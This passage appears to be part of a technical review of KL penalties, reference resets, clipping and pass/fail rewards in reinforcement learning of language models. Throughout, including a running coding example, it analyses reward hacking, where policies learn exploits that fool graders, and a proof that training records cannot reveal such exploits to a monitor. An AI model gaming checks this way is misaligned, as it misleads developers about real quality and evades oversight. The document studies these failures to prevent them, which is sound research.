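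Kwa and colleagues find the same problem with an agent that picks at random among the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which they note could model a satisficer. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average true reward of the accepted outputs returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always reflects an extreme error. The average true reward rises without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent. Both results need slightly stronger conditions on the tails than before.

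Light-tailed errors are not enough if the error depends on quality. In one counterexample, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Although the error averages zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go to mediocre outputs, and the benefit of a higher threshold eventually disappears.

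These results hold in the limit of ever-higher aspiration levels. A satisficer with a fixed, moderate level has an advantage over a policy constrained only by the same KL divergence. Choosing at random among the top 1% of reference outputs gives a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and makes no output more than 100 times as likely as under the reference policy. A one-in-a-million act can therefore rise to one in 10,000 at most, while a policy constrained only to stay within 4.6 nats could raise it to 38%.

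Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by a chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards, on strings that the chat model would almost never write. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

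This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. A light-tailed total reward also does not prove that the error is light-tailed. If the error were light-tailed and independent of quality, overoptimization should not occur, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on quality, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

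One repair is to bound the reward, which rules out unlimited proxy gains. That assumes extreme outcomes don't matter, which would be wrong for an agent trading stocks, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. A bound also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. The graded score never exceeds 2, but exploits still make up 99.1% of outputs at a β of 0.1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. It proves that a fixed budget then keeps the proxy reward finite if the tails shrink faster than any power of the reward, even if they are heavier than exponential.

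### How much budget the preference data can support

Even with light tails, a larger budget helps only as far as the reward model can tell good outputs from bad. Aouad and colleagues ask how far that is for a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons between pairs of outputs. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. They prove that no policy can gain more than

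$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm comes from a counting argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average no more than $2pM$ of them are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows only like $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. If $p$ is 1%, then 1,000 comparisons support a budget of about 3 nats and a million support about 10. This thousandfold increase in data raises the ceiling from about 2.5 to 4.5 standard deviations.

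To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each trained model, they increased the optimization pressure using both best-of-n selection and the reweighting formula, and recorded the highest true reward reached. They did this on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt.

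A linear function of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no noise, and 95% to 96% when random errors flipped about a third of them. A straight line in $M$ explained far less, at 57% for the smallest model. The evidence for the square root is weaker than for the logarithm, because plain $\ln M$ fitted the smallest model's peaks about equally well.

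The fits concern the height of the peak, so they support the recommended budget only indirectly. Rewards for individual prompts were also visibly non-normal, and no policy was actually trained with reinforcement learning. The theory gives an upper bound on the gain, so it shows when a larger budget stops helping but not how much harm it does, because the formula has no term for exploits.

### A reference policy that only imitates

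For a language model, the reference policy is usually an imitation of people, learned from their text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a policy close to the imitator does not keep it close to the people. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Training the imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, and the KL penalty limits KL(policy ‖ imitator), but together these do not limit KL(policy ‖ people).

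Suppose people never commit some act and the imitator commits it 1% of the time. The people's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

Cohen and colleagues expect this gap to be widest in new situations. They study an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For every hypothesis, there is another that fits all past data equally well but switches to a policy that nearly maximizes reward after some unprecedented event.

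If describing the event and the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator must give the second hypothesis at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. For 20 bits, that factor is about one in a million, so a KL divergence of 13.9 nats would be enough to make the switch certain. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that are still unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly.

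No real model is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The reward was an automatic classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. The teacher could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

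With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher achieved this only some of the time. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, silence was the natural continuation, so it added almost no divergence. Empty replies were at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so low divergence per token did not indicate normal behaviour. When a language model compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

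The experiment supports the claim that a modest KL budget can lead an imitator to adopt a simple behaviour that people rarely show. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic. Silence was also simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment did not confirm the part of the theory that links simplicity to high reward.

As a fix, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes the people being imitated, the imitator never makes an action more likely than they do. Any upper limit on a policy's KL divergence from the imitator then also applies to its divergence from the people. The fix also assumes that someone is available to help and that the people never do the harmful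 thing themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

### Penalizing the states a policy visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the reference policy but penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL. They apply the penalty to how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, instead of to its choice of action in each state.

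Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of new to reference probability, minus 1, while KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. An output that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 999 in the chi-squared average and 6.9 in the KL average. A KL limit of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared limit of 99 are each just large enough to let a policy always choose among the top 1% of reference outputs. A policy could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to 38% under this KL limit, but only to 1% under the chi-squared limit.

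The second change matters for agents that act over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward penalized the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one reply, penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing actions.

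Laidlaw and colleagues assume that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For any policy that goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes, they prove that

$$\frac{J_2(\pi)-J_2(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_1(\pi)-J_1(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_1}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

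where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average proxy and true reward, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence. If training makes the right-hand side positive, the true reward must have risen. This leads them to maximize the proxy reward minus $\sigma_1\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the square root of the divergence. They know of no such guarantee for KL penalties on actions.

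They compared the penalties in five environments. The median true reward in three of them, with the best coefficient for each penalty, was:

| Policy | Traffic control (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

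Both penalties prevented the collapse. The new one helped most with glucose, where the KL penalty failed to improve on the reference policy, and made little difference for the chatbot. In practice, developers can't use true reward to choose the best coefficient. The new method also needs a second neural network to estimate the divergence over states, which can't be calculated directly.

In the coding task, the optimal policy depends heavily on the estimate of $r$. Exploits are so rare in the base model that the graded score has a correlation of 0.988 with the true reward. With the recommended coefficient, the optimal policy writes correct programs 96% of the time and exploits 4% of the time, while the best KL penalty yields 78% correct programs. But if the developer overestimates the correlation as 0.999, the penalty is too weak and the optimal policy writes only exploits. This mistake is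 easy to make because a sample of 500 base-model programs has a 61% chance of containing no exploits, in which case the measured correlation is 1 and the penalty is set to zero.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the guarantee weak against the worst true reward that the assumed correlation allows. They train the policy against that worst case, and in five environments their policy did better on this worst-case measure than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their method still requires a value for $r$, and it doesn't cover states that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation.

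## How developers tune, reset and drop KL penalties

Training under a KL penalty has a fixed end point only while the coefficient β and the reference policy stay the same. Developers choose both, and they usually find β by trying several values. Some replace the reference policy partway through a run, and some leave the penalty out.

### The first careful measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward rises and falls as training raises a proxy reward. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold score, as the true reward. They had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a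 policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Measured from the initial policy's average, the gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

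Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different functional forms, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it still held when they then tested it on up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near zero KL divergence, because its slope becomes infinite there.

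Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores, but the size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who expects more capable models to exploit a proxy harder, though the comparison covers only two policies, both from the GPT-3 family.

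Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied β and found that the gold score depended only on the policy's divergence from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given divergence. They call this effect "akin to early stopping". The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, as intended, so the gap between proxy and gold score widened.

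The coding task has the same property, because every stopping point matches some value of β. Gao and colleagues add that their result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer picks before training, such as the size of each update.

They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to produce the same change in gold score. Divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in unpenalized reinforcement learning. Some changes to a policy add many nats without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal and add very few. A limit of 10 nats therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of optimization pressure.

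### Resetting the reference policy

As a policy moves away from its reference, the penalty grows until moving further would add more penalty than reward. A developer who wants more progress can lower β or reset the reference to a copy of the current policy. Resetting returns the measured divergence to zero, so the policy can keep changing.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out where repeated resets lead. Suppose that each round of training reaches its exact optimum. The first round multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales. The second does the same to the result, which gives $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{2r(y)/\beta}$ before rescaling. After $k$ rounds,

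$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}\;=\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta/k)}.$$

This is the optimum of a single round with coefficient $\beta/k$. Ten rounds at a β of 1 end at the same policy as one round at 0.1. In the coding task with graded scoring, the rounds look like this:

| Rounds at β = 1 | Correct programs | Exploits | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the base model (nats) |
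|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 0.5% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 77.0% | 7.7% | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 56.5% | 41.9% | 0.13 | 3.06 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.01 | 6.81 |

No round moves the policy by more than 0.14 nats, so a developer who monitors only the current penalty sees nothing unusual while exploits take over. With resets, β limits how far the policy moves in each round rather than in total, so its final distance from the original model depends on the number of rounds. The penalty then delays the exploits but doesn't prevent them. A developer could restore a limit on total movement by fixing the number of resets in advance, or by also capping the divergence from the original model.

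### Resets in long runs

Developers reset the reference because a fixed one limits learning. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 tasks with automatically checked answers, covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which draws several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

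When the researchers extended their first run, its score on a set of programming problems suddenly dropped. They reset the reference policy, cleared the optimizer's stored information about past updates and restarted with the same settings. Validation scores then began to improve again. Eight runs in sequence, with several resets, raised average scores by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

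The gains can't all be attributed to the resets, because each reset also cleared the optimizer state, and later runs changed the data, the reward, the number of answers per prompt and the maximum length. The penalty coefficient β was also only 0.0001. With that value, one extra point of reward would multiply an output's relative probability by $e^{10{,}000}$ at the exact optimum, so the penalty does almost nothing to limit where training ends. It can still affect training along the way. Liu, Diao and colleagues observed that the penalty could come to dominate late in training and shrink the policy's updates.

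Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, give a cleaner comparison of fixed and reset references. They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to solve a mathematics problem and then judge their own solution, with β at 0.01. One version kept the reference fixed, and the other reset it at steps 273, 546 and 819. With the fixed reference, the divergence almost stopped growing late in training and the reward rose only slowly, so the penalty did seem to constrain the models. After each reset the divergence fell to about zero, and the final reward was higher than with a fixed reference at all three sizes.

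On five mathematics benchmarks, resets raised the average share of correct solutions by 0.6 to 1.5 points and the accuracy of the models' self-assessment by 1.7 to 6.2 points. The gains in solving are small, and the 3-billion-parameter model did worse with resets on one benchmark.

Pan and colleagues explain the plateau with a version of the inequality that gave the square-root limit. In this version, the average reward cannot exceed the KL divergence plus a constant that depends on the reference policy. They argue that if the divergence stops growing, this upper bound stops growing too. But their reward never exceeds 1 and the constant is never negative, so the bound does not limit the reward once the divergence reaches 1 nat. The ordinary trade-off between reward and penalty is a simpler explanation.

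### Why resets can beat a weaker penalty

Although resets amount in theory to a lower β, they worked better than simply lowering β when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on a summarization task, again with a large reward model in place of human judges. Summaries from a trained model with 1 billion parameters were rated above a reference summary 62.2% of the time with the best fixed penalty and 78.1% with resets. A schedule that divided β by the round number also did worse than resets. After five resets, a β of 0.3 gave about the same proxy reward as a β of 0.06 without resets, as expected from the derivation, but the true reward was clearly higher with resets.

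The derivation assumes exact optimization, but in practice the result also depends on the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues think that the advantage comes from flat regions, where a small change to the model's parameters barely affects the reward. Many exploits depend on a narrow detail, such as odd formatting that confuses a judge, and lose the reward after a slight change, while a good answer tends to keep it. In their runs, the gradient (the slope that training follows) grew steeper after each reset and flattened once the reward had stabilized. As it flattened, the reward model's errors on the policy's outputs declined. Continuing a round past the plateau therefore means that the next round starts from a policy that the reward model judges more accurately.

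This suggested penalizing steepness directly. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective and needs no reference policy. On a set of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons after training with no penalty, 49.2% with resets, 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. Resets also did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, by half a point.

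The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, and neither assumption fits text very well. Ackermann and colleagues also concede that the method could favour flat regions where the proxy is wrong. An exploit that works in many wordings, such as flattering the user, might well lie in such a region.

Gradient regularization doesn't change which policy perfect optimization would reach either. The gradient is zero at every exact maximum, flat or sharp, so the extra term vanishes there and the policy that scores highest on the proxy still scores highest with the term included. In the coding task with graded scoring, that policy writes only exploits. The method makes real training less likely to reach it but doesn't limit how far the trained policy can go.

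### Recipes without a penalty

Several recent training recipes leave out the KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO, has no KL term in its objective, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Ackermann and colleagues list the 2025 reports on the GLM-4.5 and OLMo 3 models as further examples, and say that developers of such recipes want to let the policy move further from the base model. According to Liu, Diao and colleagues, DAPO and others similarly argue that a model learning to reason at length will naturally diverge from its starting point, so penalizing that divergence makes little sense.

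Developers also drop the penalty to save memory. The usual penalty requires the reference policy's probability for every piece of text that the current policy produces, so the developer has to keep a second model available. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, trained a model with 20 billion parameters for Indian entrance examinations on two processors and dropped the penalty because both models together did not fit in memory. They trained only small added components, about 0.15% of all parameters, and left the original weights unchanged. Switching these components off would in principle recover the reference policy without a second copy, so they may have been able to keep the penalty.

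| Recipe | KL penalty | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | None | Huang and colleagues |
| GLM-4.5, OLMo 3 | None | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Aryabhata 2 | None | Rastogi and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Kept, for stability | Ackermann and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | β = 0.001 | Huang and colleagues |
| NVIDIA's 1.5-billion-parameter model | β = 0.0001, with resets | Liu, Diao and colleagues |
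| FABSVer | β = 0.01, with resets | Pan and colleagues |

These are all open models or published research methods. Closed laboratories disclose little about how they train, so we can't tell from this list whether the most capable deployed models were trained with a KL penalty, or how large it was. The coefficients are also not strictly comparable, because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward.

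Developers drop the penalty mainly where an automatic check supplies the reward, on the view that such a reward is harder to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two situations directly. They trained small models on school mathematics problems, once with a rule that checks the final answer and once with a language model as judge, and measured true accuracy on new problems:

| Training method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
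|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge and no penalty, the larger model fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. Ackermann and colleagues saw a model get undeserved reward from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags. The comparison is slightly unfair to the KL penalty because they took β from earlier experiments without tuning it, but tried two learning rates for each of the other methods.

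The rule wasn't perfectly safe either. The reward also included points for formatting, and without a KL penalty the smaller model learned to prioritize formatting over correct answers.

### What the penalty still does

A KL penalty can be worth keeping for reasons that have little to do with exploits. One is that it can help preserve entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices. Entropy often collapses in long runs, meaning the policy settles early on a narrow set of answers. GRPO then produces little training signal, because it compares answers to the same prompt, and answers that all score the same provide none.

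Liu, Diao and colleagues found that even a β of 0.0001 slowed this collapse. DAPO's looser limit on each update also helped, as did a bonus that switches on when entropy gets too low. They combined the small penalty with DAPO's limit. They think the case for removing the penalty applies mostly to base models that have not yet learned to reason at length from examples. Their starting model already reasoned coherently, so staying near it was useful.

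Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, found a much larger effect on a toy problem. A small network had to reverse a sequence of seven symbols and received a reward only if the whole sequence was right. GRPO got 14.5% of sequences wrong with a KL penalty and 66.6% without. With eight symbols, the error rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. Rewards this sparse give the policy little guidance, and the penalty evidently kept the updates from ruining it. A network that reverses short sequences is very different from a language model, but the result contradicts the idea that a reliable check makes the penalty unnecessary.

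Longer runs are harder to keep stable. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using DAPO until its score on competition problems peaked, then continued from that checkpoint with a KL penalty toward it. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the score still fell, but later than without a penalty. With β at 1, the score didn't fall, but the model stopped improving. Because training and test problems used the same checker, Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to solution patterns that worked on the training problems and failed on new ones.

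These results are consistent with a fixed penalty having a fixed optimum. If that optimum is past the peak, the penalty slows the policy's approach to it and then holds the policy at that bad point. The same happens in the coding task at a β of 0.1, where the optimal policy writes almost only exploits.

Huang and colleagues blame the direction in which the penalty measures divergence. KL(policy ‖ reference) penalizes a policy for producing outputs that the reference rarely produces, but hardly penalizes it for giving up outputs that the reference often produces. If the reference has two equally common ways of solving a problem and the policy drops one, KL(policy ‖ reference) is only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite. In their runs, a higher β reduced KL(policy ‖ reference) sharply and KL(reference ‖ policy) much less.

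They add one correct answer from the reference policy to every group of answers the model trains on, so that training still includes methods the model might otherwise lose. They also change the objective to match this mixture and allow for periodic resets of the reference policy.

### Clipping limits each step

A recipe without a KL penalty usually still limits how fast the policy changes. The common method is clipping, from the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), which GRPO and DAPO both adopted. For each token (a short piece of text) in an answer, training computes the ratio

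$$\rho=\frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the current batch. If the answer scored well, the objective stops rewarding any further increase once $\rho$ passes $1+\epsilon$. If it scored badly, the objective stops rewarding any further decrease below $1-\epsilon$. The next batch comes from the new policy, and the allowance starts afresh.

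Clipping therefore doesn't limit how far a model can drift from where training began. At an $\epsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of one in a million can reach 50% in 72 batches if each raises it by the maximum. DAPO sets the upper limit separately so that rare tokens can rise faster. At the upper limit of 0.4 that Liu, Diao and colleagues chose, the same rise takes 39 batches. The probability of a whole answer can change even faster, because the ratios for its tokens multiply. An answer of 100 tokens could in principle become up to $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, times as likely in a single batch.

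Kaddour's own method also works relative to the latest policy, resetting the reference at every batch. It computes the exact KL-penalized optimum over each batch of sampled answers, using the policy that produced them as the reference, and trains toward that optimum. On sequences of ten symbols, the method made errors 7.4% of the time, compared with more than 99% when Kaddour removed the old policy from the formula. Limiting how far the policy moves in each batch can therefore determine whether training works, even though it doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total.

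Gao and colleagues note that PPO implicitly penalizes divergence from a recent policy, which makes divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. In their experiments, this seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, but they do not know why.

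## Pass/fail rewards and reward ceilings

A KL penalty still leaves a policy with more reward for every extra point of score. A developer can instead change the score so that it stops rising once an output is good enough. A pass/fail check does this by giving 1 to every output that meets the standard and 0 to the rest, like the crude payoff in Simon's model. To keep a graded score, a developer can flatten its top, either with a cap or with an S-shaped curve that makes extra points count for less and less.

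Training still maximizes average reward in both cases. The average of a pass/fail reward is the probability of passing, so a policy that passes 99.9% of the time scores higher than one that passes 99%.

### The base model, conditioned on passing

In the coding task, pass/fail scoring gives exploits and correct programs the same reward. The KL-penalized optimum therefore multiplies both by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, so there is one exploit for every 200 correct programs at any β.

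| β | Correct programs | Exploits | Failing programs | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 0.2% | 59.4% | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 87.1% | 0.4% | 12.4% | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 1.60 |
| Approaching 0 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.60 |

As β goes to zero, the policy approaches the base model conditioned on passing, which is equivalent to sampling from the base model and throwing away every output that fails. This divides the probability of each passing output by the base model's pass rate of 0.201, so the KL divergence rises no higher than $\ln(1/0.201)$, or 1.60 nats. Under graded scoring, a β of 0.1 gave a KL divergence of 6.81 nats, and 99.1% of outputs were exploits.

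This restrains the exact optimum. Repeatedly resetting the reference policy is equivalent to lowering β, so it leads to the same end point and no further. If the check passes every correct program, the true reward also can't fall below the base model's at any β, because the optimum never makes a passing output less likely than it was under the base model.

The quality of the end point depends on how the base model passes. Suppose that on a harder problem, 0.1% of the base model's outputs are correct programs and another 0.1% are exploits. Conditioning on passing makes each 500 times as likely, so half of the outputs are exploits. If the base model never solves the problem, every passing output is an exploit.

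### Why training can end somewhere else

Without a penalty, a policy that writes only correct programs and one that writes only exploits both score 1, although the first is 1.61 nats from the base model and the second is 6.91. A KL penalty favours the conditioned base model, but only weakly at the coefficients developers often use. At a β of 0.001, switching from the conditioned base model to a policy that writes only exploits lowers the penalized reward by about 0.005 points. An exact optimizer would avoid this small loss, but noisy training might not.

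Where unpenalized training ends depends on how its updates work. The simplified training rule from the section on early stopping multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded outputs by the same factor, so it preserves their ratio. Ordinary gradient ascent need not. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a small example in which the policy has one adjustable number for each kind of output and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct output, $p_H$ that of an exploit, and $p$ their sum. Gradient ascent then changes the logarithm of the ratio $p_H/p_G$ at the rate

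$$(1-p)(p_H-p_G).$$

Whichever kind of passing output is more common therefore becomes even more common relative to the other. This would help in the coding task, where exploits start out far rarer than correct programs and would eventually vanish. If exploits started out more common, they would eventually replace the correct programs, even though both earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues don't claim that every neural network behaves this way.

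Large models often change less in pass/fail training than the lack of a KL penalty might suggest. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after training with DAPO, which doesn't use one. At more than 83% of token positions, the two versions predicted the next token almost identically. However, replacing a small number of the trained model's token choices with the base model's lowered its accuracy to the base model's level. A few tokens can determine what an answer does, so a model that changes little at most positions could still switch to exploiting the reward.

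### When every sampled answer passes

With a pass/fail reward, group-based training can stop pushing altogether on a problem that the model has solved. For a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, Parascandolo, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *BFS-PO*, give the GRPO advantage of answer $i$, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, as

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

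If six of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each failing one −1.73. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy. This resembles Simon's seller, who stops looking after an acceptable offer. But the advantages are also zero if all eight passing answers are exploits, and then nothing moves the policy back toward correct programs.

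Such prompts waste a developer's computing. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of prompts with only passing answers kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the updates noisier. It introduces dynamic sampling, which discards every prompt whose answers all pass or all fail and draws new ones until the batch is full. With this change, training reached the same performance faster.

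Dynamic sampling shifts training toward problems that the model solves only some of the time. Suppose the model passes half of its training problems 99% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, with 16 answers per prompt. About 85% of the groups for the easy problems contain only passes, compared with almost none for the hard ones. After filtering, the hard problems make up 87% of the batch instead of half. The standard for each answer stays fixed, but training moves to harder problems as the model succeeds, much as Simon's chooser aims higher after success.

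The hardest problems also drop out, because groups with no passing answer give no training signal either. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes DAPO for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium difficulty, and samples more answers to harder prompts to find one that passes. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage of correct answers on hard prompts. Both methods put more pressure on problems where passes are rare, and if the check has a loophole, exploits are likely to make up a large share of the passes on those problems.

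### When exploits gain share

Moya and colleagues derive the exact condition under which exploits make up a growing share of passing outputs. They assume noise-free gradient ascent and a fixed verifier that passes every correct output. Let $q$ be the exploits' current share of passing outputs, and let $G$, $H$ and $N$ stand for correct outputs, exploits and failing outputs. For each group, $\bar{s}$ is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that logarithm fastest. The exploit share grows if and only if

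$$(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N)\;+\;q\,\|\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\|^2\;>\;0.$$

The first term, called correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over failing ones also favour exploits over correct outputs. For example, if correct programs tend to be shorter than failing ones and exploits are shorter still, then learning to write short programs could help exploits the most. The second term, hack bias, reflects the exploits' own contribution to the reward gradient. It is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the gradients stay the same, so an increase in exploits can lead to further increases.

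In the example with one adjustable number per kind of output, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so exploits gain share only if they already make up more than half of the passing outputs. With positive leakage, they could grow from any share, however small. But the gradients change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee growth later.

A growing exploit share doesn't always reduce the true reward, because the policy may also be passing more often. The true reward falls when

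$$p\,\dot{q}>(1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

where the dots denote rates of change. Moya and colleagues simulated small policies whose initial passes were 10%, 30% or 50% exploits. The true reward rose throughout in the first case, rose and then fell in the second, and fell throughout in the third. The pass rate kept rising in all three.

### Why the training record is not enough

A developer who sees only the pass rate can't tell these cases apart. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete record of the prompts, outputs, passes, failures and parameter updates would not be enough to distinguish them.

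The proof compares two possible worlds with the same verifier, one where every passing output is correct and one where some are exploits. The runs in both worlds start from the same policy and use the same random choices, so they draw the same prompt and output. The verifier then gives the same result, and both policies receive the same update. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the two runs produce identical records. Any monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm in both worlds or in neither, so its chance of detecting exploits equals its chance of a false alarm.

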